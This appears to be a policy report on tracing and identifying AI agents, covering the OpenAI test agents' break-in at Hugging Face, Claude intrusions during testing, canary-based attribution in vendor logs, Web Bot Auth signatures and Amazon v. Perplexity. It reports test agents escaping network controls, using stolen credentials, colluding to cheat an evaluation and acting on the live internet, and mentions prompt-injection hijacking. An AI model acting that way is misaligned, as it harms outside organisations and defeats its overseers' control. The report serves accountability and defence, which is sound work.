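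| 27 June | Nothing yet | An alert led staff to a hacking test whose agents were misusing the research network; they let it continue |
| 5–7 July | Nothing yet | Agents had taken over an internal server; staff rebuilt it and the tests resumed |
| 13–16 July | An autonomous agent system had broken in, source unknown | Nobody had connected the tests with an outside break-in |
| 17 July | OpenAI was asking, as a customer, whether the attack had affected its data | Only what Hugging Face had published |
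| 19 July | Source still unknown | A new alert led back to the hacking test, with no sign of a link to Hugging Face |
| 20 July | OpenAI had found credentials that Hugging Face had already replaced because of the attack | Its agents were probably responsible |

Earlier accounts give different dates for the first contact. Fortune (2026), citing Reuters, put it on 20 July, while Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, dated the customer enquiry to 16 July, based on a talk by OpenAI. According to the technical report's dates, the companies had been in touch for three days before either realised they were investigating the same agents.

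A routine request revealed the connection. OpenAI's staff had found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored in an account on another company's service, and they asked Hugging Face to replace the credentials. Hugging Face answered that it had already replaced two of them during its own response, and that its investigation had found the name of an OpenAI server and the same storage account.

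### What each company's records left out

Hugging Face's logs showed what the intruders did on its platform but not who had set the agents to work, and some of the activity used leaked credentials belonging to real users. The company learned more by recovering some of the agents' logs from an outside machine that the agents had used as a base. The security writer Bruce Schneier (2026) quotes the company's later timeline at length in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*. By matching the recovered logs with its own, Hugging Face reconstructed about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July, and it inferred that the agents were trying to cheat on a test called ExploitGym. It published that analysis on 27 July, after OpenAI had come forward and begun contributing to the work.

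OpenAI had records of the test runs, the models involved and the messages that the agents had left for one another. But it could not tell from the credentials alone that they had played a part in the break-in Hugging Face had disclosed. It also needed Hugging Face to establish how much damage the agents had done there. The companies' first public accounts still described materially different routes into the system after the two had compared findings, as The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* observed.

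Exchanging evidence earlier might have saved a few days. In its disclosure of 16 July, Hugging Face said it had extracted technical traces of the intruder, but it did not list them. If it had already found the server name and the storage account and had published them, OpenAI's staff might have recognised their own server that day. Publishing them would also have shown a hostile intruder what to change, so a private channel between security teams would have been safer.

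Rob T. Lee, a co-author of a post-mortem on the incident, writes for the SANS Institute that Hugging Face rebuilt about a third of its infrastructure from clean copies. The agents had left scattered test code that its staff could not distinguish from real malware. If Hugging Face had known the source, OpenAI might have been able to identify some of that code, although a cautious company would probably have rebuilt the machines anyway. The uncertainty could also have had serious political consequences. Schneier thinks there would have been an international crisis if the model had been Chinese, and the public evidence did not rule out a Chinese model until five days after the disclosure.

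### Whether the agents would have carried an ID

Hugging Face and law enforcement investigators needed the name of the company running the agents, and Hugging Face also needed a way to reach the company's security staff at any hour. About 700 agents took part in the attack, according to SC Media UK's *1,200 OpenAI agents colluded to cheat evaluations*, which reports on a review by METR and the AI safety group Redwood Research. With that many agents, separate IDs for each instance would have helped only if they led back to a common source. The links between instances that Chan and colleagues proposed could have grouped the agents under the same set of tests.

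Any ID given to these agents would probably not have reached the victims. OpenAI controlled outgoing traffic from its test environment, and its report lists "insufficient attribution" of a model's network activity among the risks those controls were meant to address. The agents got around the controls and then worked from someone else's machine. If OpenAI's software had added an ID at the approved exit, requests from that machine would not have included it. A scheme based on user accounts could have been worse than having no ID, because it would have pointed to the people whose credentials the agents had taken.

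The companies found each other through a server name, a storage account and some reused credentials, none of which was intended as an ID. This worked only because OpenAI had kept records, searched them and contacted Hugging Face. If a criminal group had run an open-weight model on its own hardware, nobody would have contacted Hugging Face.

### The organisations that Claude models entered

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to check its own tests. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 cybersecurity test runs. It began the review on 23 July and by the next day had identified three cases in which Claude models had entered the systems of real organisations. On 27 July it notified those organisations and Irregular, the outside firm whose test environment had given the models internet access because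 of a misunderstanding. Anthropic announced the cases publicly on 30 July.

The organisations were not looking for an intruder. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that none of them had discovered the break-ins before that week, and that Anthropic declined to name the organisations. The journalist Chan Ho-Him (2026) reported in *Anthropic discloses that Claude broke out of its cage* that two had not noticed. An ID in their access logs might have helped them reconstruct events afterwards, but it would not have prompted them to look.

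Anthropic's first search also missed a case. Infosecurity Magazine reports that the company disclosed a fourth intrusion on 9 September, after a wider search of 481 million transcripts found no others. Anthropic has since given METR access for an independent investigation, including to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents. This is a partial check on whether the company has found everyone it should notify.

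In a separate incident, the responsible party was instead the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a test in which the Institute deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access and the model took unauthorised actions on the live internet. The Institute itself reported the incident on 4 August. If an affected company had been given only the model's name, it would have complained to Anthropic, although the Institute was running the test and was better placed to stop it.

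### Contact points and the duty to notify

A contact point is a more modest requirement than an ID. It gives a victim a way to reach someone who can stop the agent, and it need not reveal the operator's name or anything about the model. GitHub could have provided one for MJ Rathbun by forwarding messages. Victims also need to be reachable. Anthropic tried to warn the three organisations in July but reached only two.

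If the victim has noticed nothing, the developer has to make the first contact, and a duty to notify would require it to do so. It is hard to decide when that duty should begin. OpenAI informed Hugging Face on the same day that it found the connection. But its report also says that on 26 May, agents in an unrelated project used leaked credentials to create a repository on Hugging Face. Around that time, an internal team had noticed agents gaining internet access that the rules did not allow. OpenAI has found no evidence that the May activity was connected with the later break-in. If the duty began with any unauthorised use of another person's account, OpenAI would have had something to report in May, though only if its staff had followed up the early signs. A duty that depended on confirmed harm to a company's systems would have begun on 20 July.

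Lawmakers would also have to decide who should receive the notice. On 28 July, OpenAI disclosed that the agents had used four accounts on four other services, and said it would notify their owners. Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, reports that the cloud company Modal Labs then confirmed that an agent had accessed its systems. Hugging Face soon clarified that Modal's own infrastructure was intact and that the agents had used an unsecured program belonging to one of Modal's customers. That customer needed the warning most, but a notice to Modal would have reached it only if Modal passed it on.

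For now, much of this depends on the developers. For future incidents, OpenAI plans to decide in advance who coordinates notices to affected parties "where appropriate", but its plan gives no deadline. Two US representatives introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July, citing the Hugging Face break-in as an example of the danger. According to the article *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, the bill would require reports only for a few kinds of events, such as ten or more deaths, $100 million in damage or a loss of control, and only when they happen outside "structured testing". The Hugging Face and Claude intrusions all began in tests, so the bill probably would not have required a report on any of them. It also applies only to large developers, so it would not cover people like MJ Rathbun's operator.

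## Tracing an agent through the model vendor's logs

The victim of a harmful agent and the model vendor usually each hold part of the evidence, as in the Hugging Face break-in. The victim sees what the agent did, such as the messages it sent or the pages it requested. The vendor sees the model's input and output text and knows which account used the model. But the victim doesn't know the account name, and the vendor can't tell which of its many sessions a complaint is about.

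Chocron and colleagues (2026), in *Who Owns This Agent?*, propose a way to connect these records after the harm has begun. The method doesn't require operators to disclose anything in advance, so it could work on agents that carry no ID. It also needs no standing register of who owns which agent, unlike schemes in which a state keeps one.

Agent attribution, as the paper calls this task, means linking an observed action to the account responsible for the model calls behind it. Existing methods of tracing AI output can't do this. A watermark in a scam message, or a fingerprint of the model's typical answers, can at best show which model wrote the message, and many customers may use that model. Only the vendor can look up the account, and it needs something to search its logs for. The paper therefore proposes placing a recognisable signal, called a canary, in text that the agent will read.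 When the agent passes the text to its model, the signal enters the vendor's logs.

### How a search works

The protocol involves five parties. An operator runs an agent on an account with a vendor. The agent harms a victim, who reports the harm to an authority, a body permitted to request searches. In one of the paper's examples, a badly configured price-monitoring agent sends millions of queries an hour to another company's service and slows it down for everyone else. The operator means no harm and may not know about the problem, and the affected company cannot tell whom to contact.

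The authority first works out what the agent reads. If the agent accepts messages, such as by chat or telephone, the authority can send it a signal directly. If not, the authority has to leave the signal somewhere the agent is likely to go. This is easy with the price-monitoring agent, which keeps returning to the same service and reading the replies, but harder with an agent that moves from one target to another. If the authority guesses wrongly, the agent never reads the signal and the search finds nothing, but the mistake does not implicate anyone else.

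The authority then records the time τ at which the agent read the signal, which it can get from a message's timestamp or from an alert that goes off when something opens a planted file. It sends the vendor a description of the signal and a time window, [τ − δ, τ + δ], where δ allows for queueing delays and differences between clocks. If the authority does not know which vendor the agent uses, it can send the same request to several.

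The vendor checks the inputs of every session that was active in the time window and ranks the matches. A session here is one conversation or one attempt at a task, so the search first finds something close to an instance and then the account behind it. The vendor can warn the account holder, slow or suspend the account, or pass the result to the authority for an investigation or legal proceedings, but the victim may learn only that the agent has stopped.

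### Lexical and semantic signals

A lexical signal is a distinctive sequence of tokens, the fragments of text that a model processes. It could be a random code, a filename or a case number. The vendor finds it by searching for the exact sequence. Any long enough passage also counts if no other session in the window contains it.

Ordinary processing can destroy an exact sequence, as when a telephone agent mishears a code or a browsing agent summarises a page before its model reads it. A semantic signal is a meaning, style or structure, such as a caller's emotional state or the kind of organisation a web page belongs to. It survives processing better because many wordings can express it. The vendor detects the signal with a classifier, a small program trained to recognise it.

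Many innocent callers are angry, so a single semantic property identifies nobody. The authority therefore uses a combination. It starts from a list N of n candidate properties that are about equally common in ordinary text, draws a secret set K of k properties at random, and works them into what the agent will read. If P(x) is the set of listed properties found in session x, the vendor declares a match when

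|P(x) ∩ K| ≥ m,

that is, when the session contains at least m of the k chosen properties. A lexical search is the simple case in which k and m are both 1.

The rule can fail in two ways. The true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of marked sessions that match, so a low TPR means that the search often misses the agent. The false-positive rate (FPR) is the probability that an unmarked session matches anyway:

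β(K, m) = Pr[ |P(x) ∩ K| ≥ m ], for an unmarked session x.

Suppose k is 5 and each property appears in a tenth of ordinary conversations, independently of the others. An innocent conversation then has about a 0.86 percent chance of containing at least three of the five properties, and about a 0.05 percent chance of containing at least four. Raising m thus protects innocent users but makes the agent easier to miss. Real properties do not occur independently, since an angry caller is probably also more likely to interrupt, so Chocron and colleagues measure the false-positive rate instead of calculating it this way.

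### An example with a reference code

Suppose the small hotel suspects that one agent sent the forty booking requests it received overnight, and an authority agrees to investigate. When the next request arrives, the hotel's support desk replies that it can hold the rooms and asks the sender to quote reference K7Q2M9XD. The agent reads the message at 02:14. The authority asks the vendor to search its logs for that reference from 02:09 to 02:19, when, say, 200,000 sessions were active.

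The code has eight characters, each drawn at random from 26 letters and ten digits, so there are 36⁸, or about 2.8 trillion, possible codes. Suppose each session also contains 100 other strings of the same form, which is probably a large overestimate. The vendor would then compare the hotel's code with 20 million strings, and the chance of a coincidental match would be about 1 in 140,000. A four-character code would have only 1.7 million possibilities, and the vendor would expect around twelve false matches.

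With a long code, the greater risk is that several sessions really contained it. If the hotel's employee drafted the message with a writing assistant that runs on the same vendor's model, the employee's session will match too. A sub-agent's session might also match if the booking agent passed it the message. Before the vendor suspends an account, somebody has to check what each matching session was doing.

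The matching account may also belong to an intermediary. If the booking agent is the travel company's assistant, the vendor's records lead to the travel company, which has to search its own records for the customer. If somebody runs the agent at home with their own API key, the account is theirs, but they may not have intended the harm. When an outsider hijacks an agent, Chocron and colleagues treat the account holder as responsible for the session but the outsider as the immediate cause of the harm.

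### What the experiments found

Chocron and colleagues tested the method on conversations, web pages and hacking exercises. They generated 200,000 twelve-turn conversations with the model Qwen 2.5-7B-Instruct. The signals in these were 30 writing patterns that could appear in the human's messages. They also inserted signals into a sample of web pages drawn from 10,000 pages in Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. The hacking agent, built on Qwen 3.5-9B, had up to 20 turns to find a hidden string on each of fifteen purpose-built websites.

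Lexical signals worked almost perfectly when the operator did nothing to remove them. The search found every reference code planted in a conversation and every random identifier in a hacking exercise. On web pages, the main risk was that the agent's software would discard the code before the model saw it. Simple extraction programs kept nearly all the visible codes. The paper plots eight of the 30 kinds of visible code, and each of those eight still got through more than 60 percent of the time when a language model chose which parts of the page to keep.

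The table gives results for semantic signals when nobody was trying to evade the search.

| Setting | Properties required (m of k) | Marked sessions found (TPR) | Unmarked sessions wrongly matched (FPR) | Unmarked sessions tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 3 of 5 | 96.4% | 1.5% | 180,000 |
| Conversations | 6 of 9 | 79.0% | 0.20% | 180,000 |
| Web pages | 4 of 5 | 96.9% | 10.6% | About 200,000 |
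| Web pages | 5 of 5 | 86.3% | 2.0% | About 200,000 |
| Hacking exercises | 4 of 5 | 96.4% | 3.6% | 150 |

Even a low false-positive rate can produce many false matches, because the vendor applies it to every session in the window. If the hotel's agent worked by telephone and the authority had to use speech patterns instead of a code, a rate of 1.5 percent would produce about 3,000 false matches among 200,000 sessions. Requiring six of nine patterns to match would reduce these to about 400, but the search would miss the agent one time in five.

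The authority could repeat the exercise with a new secret set and keep only the accounts that matched both times. If the errors were independent, on average 0.8 innocent accounts out of 200,000 would remain, but the right account would match twice only 62 percent of the time. The errors may well be correlated, because a customer whose callers talk in a certain way will have similar callers every day. Semantic search is therefore best used to produce a list for human review, which is how Chocron and colleagues describe its output.

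Some of the detection rates are also uncertain. In the web and hacking tests, the marked examples were longer than the unmarked ones, which gave the classifier more text to analyze, and the researchers did not compare examples of equal length. The hacking result for five properties is based on 28 marked sessions, of which the classifier missed one. The researchers also chose the classifier's sensitivity for those exercises after seeing how different settings performed. All the experiments used synthetic conversations rather than a vendor's real logs.

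Planting signals could also interfere with a legitimate agent's work. The hacking agent solved 46 percent of its exercises with no signals on the website, 50 percent with three semantic signals and 21 percent with five. These figures vary too much, and come from too few sessions, to show whether the signals affected its performance.

The amount of computation a search takes depends on how many sessions were active in the window, not on how much the vendor has stored altogether. In tests on collections of 2,000 to 13,000 web documents, the time needed to search for a lexical code rose in proportion to the number of documents. Searching the tokens directly was about twice as fast as searching the characters. Semantic search takes more resources, because the vendor has to run a classifier on every session and keep its inputs for a short time. Some vendors already run similar classifiers to detect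 misuse and could build on those.

An operator who tries to evade the search can reduce detection, severely in some of the conversation tests, but this often makes the agent worse at its task.

### Whether there is a log to search

The method does not work if the operator runs the model on their own hardware, because no vendor receives the text. If the operator switches between vendors, as MJ Rathbun's did, an authority would have to ask all of them, and at least one would have to cooperate.

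If the agent is still running, the vendor needs to keep its logs only for the short time from when the signal is planted until the search. After the agent has stopped, a search is possible only if the vendor still has the logs and the agent read something distinctive. In Shambaugh's case, the agent presumably read his message closing its submission before it wrote the attack. A long enough sentence from that message could have served as a lexical signal, although other people's agents may also have read it once the story spread.

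OpenAI keeps logs of API use (requests that customers' software sends to its models) for up to 30 days by default. It may keep them longer if the law requires it or if doing so is reasonably necessary to protect a third party from harm. Asking OpenAI quickly to preserve relevant records could therefore prevent their deletion. But approved customers can have the content of their requests excluded from these logs, in which case there may be no text to search.

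Anthropic keeps less by default. According to its *API and data retention*, it does not ordinarily retain API prompts and outputs, but it requires 30 days' retention for its most capable models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2. If its automated safety systems flag a session, it may keep the content for up to two years. When customers use these models through Amazon Bedrock or Google Cloud's Agent Platform, the cloud provider holds the retained data, so an authority might have to send its request to that provider.

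Anthropic introduced the 30-day requirement in June 2026. Its *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that some attacks become visible only across many requests. Businesses objected that the requirement made it difficult to use the models with sensitive information. *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (Willing, 2026) reported that by September the company was retreating from the requirement for large customers. Under the replacement, eligible customers keep the data in their own storage.

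OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) also describes automated checks that look for misuse across a customer's sessions while the content stays on the customer's systems, or on OpenAI's under keys that the customer controls. OpenAI's staff learn only the type and severity of a problem, unless the customer chooses to share more. Similar software could perhaps also look for a reference code and report a match, but OpenAI describes the checks as a way to detect misuse, not to answer requests from outside.

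These arrangements are open mainly to businesses that pass an approval process, so a scammer would probably struggle to get one. But a scammer could use a product whose deployer has one. The authority would then need the deployer's logs, and the deployer might have deleted them or might itself be the suspect.

### Whether the vendor will report what it finds

The protocol assumes that the vendor searches properly and reports the result honestly. But a vendor may be reluctant to expose a valuable customer, and it has a more serious conflict of interest if the agent is its own. An authority could test the vendor by running an agent on an ordinary account, planting a signal and checking whether the vendor finds it. This test would catch a vendor with poor search tools, but not one that conceals only certain customers.

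Intermediaries create a similar problem. *TRACE* (2026), a paper on watermarking the recorded actions of agents, considers a reseller that provides another company's agent to its own customers. Because the reseller processes every action for billing, it can edit or delete the logs that would show where the agent came from. The vendor's own logs would still show the reseller's account, but the vendor would need the reseller to name the customer.

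### Who may start a search

The search covers everyone with an active session in the window, and nearly all of them have nothing to do with the incident. Their sessions may include medical questions, legal problems or a company's unpublished plans. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026) uses a medical agent to illustrate the general conflict between auditing and privacy. The agent must leave an audit trail because its errors could be catastrophic, but the trail may contain intimate details about patients.

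Chocron and colleagues limit the intrusion by having the vendor search its own logs. The authority supplies the signal and the time, and never sees the content of unrelated sessions. They also want vendors to accept requests only from authorised parties, keep an auditable record of each request, and review matches through their abuse teams or a legal process before acting. The number of properties required for a match should depend on what will happen to the account holder. Three matching properties out of five might justify a closer look by the abuse team, but suspending an account or giving the police a name on that basis would be reckless.

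Letting victims start searches themselves would be faster, but it would also let a harasser pose as a victim to identify someone. A person who wanted to know who ran an anonymous account could send its agent a code and then complain about the agent. A vendor could reduce this risk by accepting reports from anyone but requiring a court order before disclosing a name. In many cases, it could just forward a warning to the account holder, which would have been enough for the operator of the price-monitoring agent.

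The greatest danger to privacy is an authority that misuses its access. A government could put a distinctive sentence on a web page about a banned protest, then ask a vendor which accounts' assistants had read it. Keeping unrelated sessions private would not protect these users, because everyone whose assistant read the page would be a correct match. A vendor therefore needs evidence of the harm, and of where the authority placed the signal, before it searches. An auditor could later compare the two, and should be suspicious if the authority put the signal on a public page when it could have sent it directly to the agent.

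## Signed web requests that say which service an agent comes from

With Web Bot Auth, a website can check which service an automated visitor comes from when its first request arrives, whereas a search of a vendor's logs can start only after an agent has caused trouble. The travel company's software would add a digital signature to each request its assistant sends, and the hotel's website would check the signature against keys the company publishes.

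Cloudflare, which filters and delivers traffic for many websites, announced the method in May 2025. A working group of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), a body that develops technical standards for the internet, has since adopted it. The group's September 2026 draft is *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026). Meunier works for Cloudflare, which sells services that use the method, and Major works for Google. The draft may still change.

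### Why names and internet addresses fall short

Deployers who want websites to recognise their agents usually give them a distinctive user-agent string, publish the internet addresses they connect from, or both. Anyone can copy the string. Websites also use it to decide how to display a page, so an agent that browses with Chromium, the open-source software behind Chrome, may have to send Chromium's string for pages to work properly, even if its deployer wants websites to tell it apart. This may partly explain why some agents in Staufer and colleagues' Index looked like ordinary Chrome browsers.

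Internet addresses are harder to fake, but they often belong to somebody else. If the travel company rents computers from a cloud provider, the provider lists the addresses as its own and the travel company lists them again. Little connects either list to the business using the address. The travel company could buy its own addresses, but Meunier and Major note that this is slow and expensive, and that the addresses may come with a bad reputation from an earlier owner.

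The company could also agree on a secret password with each website. That might work for a few large partners, but not for an assistant that may visit the website of any hotel in the world. A thief could also steal the password from any website that holds it. A signature avoids these problems because the hotel needs only the public key, which it can look up without having dealt with the company before.

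### One signed request

Suppose the travel company owns the domain `travel.example` and its assistant submits the hotel's booking form at 02:14. The company has already published a key directory, a short file at a fixed location on its own website that lists its current public keys. Its software adds three headers (lines of text that accompany a web request) to the booking:

- `Signature-Agent` contains the address where the hotel can find the keys.
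- `Signature-Input` lists the parts of the request that the signature covers, when the company made the signature, when it expires and which key to use. It also contains a label that marks the signature as Web Bot Auth.
- `Signature` contains the code that the company's software computed with its private key.

The signature protects only the parts it covers, and the draft leaves most of that choice to the deployer.

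| Part of the request | Must the signature cover it? | What covering it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| The hotel's domain | Yes, alone or as part of the full web address | Reusing the signature at another website |
| The address of the keys | Yes | Relabelling the request as another service's |
| The method, such as reading a page or submitting a form | No | Turning a request to read a page into a submitted form |
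| The page | No | Reusing the signature elsewhere on the hotel's site |
| A short code computed from the contents | No | Changing the dates or the number of rooms |

If the signature covers only the required parts of the request, anyone who sees the request could reuse the signature on any page of the hotel's site, with any contents, until it expires. Meunier and Major recommend a limit of 24 hours, but the travel company could choose five minutes. Encryption hides the headers from most outsiders, so a thief would most likely be someone with access to the hotel's traffic or logs. For a booking, the company should also sign the contents, since those determine what the hotel could lose. The draft doesn't require this because most automated requests only fetch pages, and the extra step would slow down software that sends large files.

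When the request arrives, the hotel's software fetches the key directory over an encrypted connection, which confirms that `travel.example` supplied the file. It selects the key named in the request, rebuilds the text that the signature covers from the request, and checks the signature and expiry time. It can then save the directory and check later requests without fetching it again. If the hotel uses a company such as Cloudflare to filter its traffic, that company can do all of this for the hotel.

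If the travel company's website is down and the hotel has no saved copy of the keys, the software can't check the signature. Meunier and Major advise websites to distinguish this from a failed check, because an outage doesn't suggest dishonesty. A website can also refuse an unsigned request and ask for a signature, and it can require the signature to include a single-use number, which stops anyone from replaying a copy.

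### What a valid signature proves

A valid signature proves that someone holding a key published at that address signed the covered parts of the request. Meunier and Major state that the signature does not establish who operates the agent, whether the agent is benign or whether anyone has authorised the request.

These gaps all matter to the hotel. A fraudster can register `travel-bookings.example`, publish a key there and send requests with valid signatures, so the hotel has to know which domain belongs to the real company. If a web page has hijacked the assistant by prompt injection, the company's software will probably still sign the resulting requests. A genuine assistant may also misunderstand its customer and ask for six rooms instead of one.

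A stolen key is also hard to cancel. The travel company can remove it from the directory, but the hotel will accept it until its saved copy of the directory expires. An example directory in the draft allows websites to keep a copy for a day, and the protocol gives the company no way to alert them sooner.

The main benefit is that the hotel can recognise the same service across requests. It can record how many bookings from `travel.example` end in cancellation, and limit or block requests from that address if there are too many. If forty requests arrive overnight, it can see whether they all come from one service. A deployer with a bad record can move to a new address. Meunier and Major accept this because they designed the protocol for honest clients that want websites to recognise them. A cautious hotel would therefore trust an unfamiliar address no more than an unsigned visitor.

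A missing signature proves nothing about a request's sender, because unsigned requests can come from people, old programs and agents whose deployers have never heard of the protocol.

Sometimes two services sign the same request. If an agent uses another company's remote browser, the browser can add its own signature, which also covers the agent's signature. The website can then see that the browser forwarded a request with the agent's signature, but not that the agent's owner allowed the browser to act. The draft leaves such delegation to other standards.

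### The Signature Agent Card

A key directory contains little besides keys. *Registry and Signature Agent card for Web bot auth* (Guerreiro, Kirazci and Meunier, 2026) proposes an optional file, called a signature agent card, in which a service describes itself. Kirazci works for Amazon and the others for Cloudflare. The card can give the service's name, a page about it, contact addresses, the purpose for which it collects data, and how many requests a website should expect. It can also state whether a user starts each request or the software scans websites on its own.

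The service or its operator supplies all of this information, and nearly every field is optional. A website can check some of the entries against what it observes. If the travel company promises at most 100 requests a second, the hotel can count them. The hotel can also see whether the assistant follows robots.txt, a file listing the pages automated visitors should avoid. But it cannot confirm what the company does with the data it collects.

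The contact address may be the most useful entry for the hotel because it would give the manager somewhere to complain, which Shambaugh lacked when MJ Rathbun attacked him. The card has no field for an incident record or a safety test, so it offers less than an AI ID, although the draft provides a way to register new fields. The draft is also unfinished. Its privacy section is mostly a placeholder, and the format for telling an agent to slow down is not yet settled.

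### Finding one customer behind a shared agent

A search engine's crawler collects pages for the company that owns it, whereas an assistant may visit the same website for thousands of different people. In August 2025 Cloudflare created a separate category for such assistants, called "signed agents". *The age of agents*, Jin-Hee Lee's announcement for Cloudflare, gives three conditions for a signed agent: end users generally direct it, the platform it runs on signs its requests with Web Bot Auth, and it complies with Cloudflare's policy. The first group consisted of ChatGPT agent, Block's Goose, Browserbase and Anchor Browser. Cloudflare, which sells bot-management tools, planned to let its business customers write rules for signed agents as a group.

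If one person uses such an agent to place fake orders, a shop that blocks the agent's signature also loses honest customers who use the same agent. Lee's *Announcing Cloudflare Account Abuse Protection* describes Cloudflare's solution, the Hashed User ID, which is an identifier computed from the username a visitor enters on a particular website. The same username always produces the same identifier on that site but a different one elsewhere. Cloudflare says it doesn't store the username. The shop can use the identifier to watch or block one account, even if its user keeps changing IP address.

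Cloudflare had introduced the identifier as a general defence against fraud and in November 2026 promoted it for use with agents. Rijo (2026), in *Websites pay for nearly all 14 AI agent problems, Cloudflare argues*, reports on the company's position paper, *Agents aren't humans (but they kinda are)*. Cloudflare mainly argues that a website and its user should keep the same relationship and responsibilities when an agent comes between them. It wants the agent and its deployer, which it calls the "Operator", to be accountable too. The position paper lists fourteen problems, such as disputed purchases, whose costs fall mostly on websites. Websites are Cloudflare's customers, and the paper describes three controls they could use that same week.

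The Hashed User ID identifies an account at one shop, so it doesn't help if the customer checks out as a guest. It is also the same whether the account is being used by the customer, any of several instances of her assistant, or a thief with her password. Cloudflare has announced a Trusted Agent Delegation coalition to develop open standards for proving who an agent works for, but Rijo notes that the company has not named the members.

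Cloudflare also offers an identity that the customer controls. According to Fortune (2026), any user can get a permanent web address that software can read, assign this identity to several agents, and use a pseudonym.

### What a shop learns from one purchase

Suppose a customer asks a hosted assistant to buy a reading lamp for up to £90 from a shop where she already has an account. The shop uses Cloudflare, and she pays with a Visa card.

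Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol is meant to help shops recognise agents that buy things for customers. Cloudflare's undated guide *Agentic Commerce* explains that agents in the scheme sign every request using the same signature standard as Web Bot Auth. Customers keep control by enrolling a card, using a passkey (a login key stored on their device) and approving each transaction. In Cloudflare's press release (2025), Visa's Jack Forestell argued that shops shouldn't have to choose between blocking bots and serving real customers. Mastercard is also working with Cloudflare on verifying agents. This account comes from the companies themselves, and all three stand to earn money if people buy through agents.

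| Layer | What the shop learns | What it still doesn't know |
|---|---|---|
| Web Bot Auth signature | Which address published the key that signed the request | Who the customer is and what she asked for |
| Signature Agent Card | The service's name, contacts and stated purpose | Whether the statements are true |
| Cloudflare's signed-agent list | Cloudflare has accepted the service under its policy | Whether this session is working properly |
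| Hashed User ID | The request uses an account the shop has seen before | Whether the account holder or a thief gave the order |
| Trusted Agent Protocol | The agent takes part in a scheme in which customers approve payments | Whether this lamp is the one she wanted |

The layers work best against someone impersonating the assistant or someone who has already abused an account. They are much weaker if the genuine assistant goes wrong. Suppose a hidden instruction on a product page causes it to choose an £85 lamp from a seller with terrible reviews. The signature is still valid, the account belongs to the customer and the price is within her limit. She might notice the problem when she approves the payment, but only if she looks closely at what she is buying.

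The deployer's side has some of the missing information. The shop could settle many disputes if it could see the part of the customer's request that set the price and described the lamp. None of the layers in the table discloses those instructions, and the customer might not want to share the rest of her conversation.

### Software identity and instance identity

All of the travel company's instances can sign with the same key and point to the same address, so a signature normally identifies the service. The company could publish a separate key address for each instance, but the hotel would then have to fetch a new directory for every session. Meunier and Major also advise against long-lived unique key identifiers unless strictly necessary, and warn that a key tied to one person would let websites track that person.

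*What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?* (Flanagan, 2026) describes a discussion at the IETF's November 2026 meeting in San Francisco about how standards have often failed to separate the identity of a piece of software from that of a particular instance. It took place in a joint session of two groups other than Web Bot Auth. One maintains OAuth, a standard that lets software act on a user's account without the user's password, and the other works on identities for running programs.

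An agent may hand part of a task to a sub-agent. Flanagan, a consultant on digital identity, asks whether a service then needs to know the sub-agent's identity or only needs proof that the sub-agent has permission to do what it is asking. The hotel, for example, could accept a booking backed by a valid payment authorisation without knowing which instance sent it, but it would need the instance's identity to report a session that had started sending nonsense.

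More detail also reveals more about the person using the agent. In Flanagan's example, someone asks an agent to find a cheap flight that suits a medical condition and gets them to a job interview they are keeping secret from their employer. The airline needs to know about the condition, and perhaps the price limit, but not about the interview. An identifier that stayed the same across services could let someone connect all of these details.

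### How much agents use signatures

Measurements of adoption are scarce. ChatGPT Agent was still the only agent signing its requests in Staufer and colleagues' count at the end of 2025. Cloudflare had named its first four signed agents several months earlier, and some of those are platforms on which other companies run agents.

Cloudflare's *The Internet has a second audience* (2026) reports that more than half the traffic reaching websites on its network is now automated and that AI agents are the fastest-growing part. This growth shows why websites want to distinguish between automated visitors, but the traffic figure combines signed and unsigned requests and includes ordinary crawlers. More useful figures would be the share of AI agent requests that carry a valid signature and the share of websites that check for one.

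Both numbers matter because a signature, like an AI ID, is useful only if others recognise it. Browserbase, which sells remote browsers for agents, compares the signature to a passport. At an earlier IETF meeting, the presenter of a session on agents and reCAPTCHA, Google's test for telling people from bots, similarly argued that agents will need special treatment to succeed, because systems that fight abuse tend to treat all automation as suspicious.

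### Amazon v. Perplexity

Identifying an agent can also make it easier to block. That possibility is central to a lawsuit between Amazon and Perplexity, an AI company whose Comet browser includes an optional agent called the Assistant. Before Comet's release, Amazon told Perplexity's chief executive that it would not allow the company's AI products into its store. Comet users could send the Assistant there anyway. Perplexity chose not to add a user-agent string showing that a user had activated the agent. Such a string would have let Amazon block the Assistant. The companies dispute whether Perplexity knowingly changed the Assistant's string after Amazon first blocked it.

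Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking, and a similar California law. In March 2026 a district court issued a preliminary injunction. The appeals court suspended the injunction while considering the case, then overturned it on 4 August. Judge Smith (2026) explained the panel's reasons in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc*.

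The main legal question was who "accesses" Amazon's computers when the Assistant shops. Comet runs on the customer's machine. The Assistant takes screenshots of the page and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions on where to go next. Perplexity argued that its servers never access Amazon's, and that the customer is the one visiting the store, as when Apple's Safari browser fills in her address at checkout. On this view, the Assistant has no intentions apart from hers.

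Amazon replied that Safari doesn't look for products on its own. Perplexity's servers direct the Assistant, and Perplexity had described it as behaving "like an efficient human shopper". Amazon also relied on an earlier case in which the same court held a company liable for continuing to send messages through Facebook after Facebook had told it to stop. Amazon's staff had spent many hours building tools to detect and block Comet, work they could have avoided if the agent had identified itself.

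The panel concluded that the customer accesses Amazon's computers, using the Assistant as a tool, so Amazon was unlikely to win under either law. It also found that the balance of harms favoured Perplexity. The Knight First Amendment Institute, which had joined two civil-liberties groups in opposing Amazon's broad reading of the hacking laws, reported the decision the same day.

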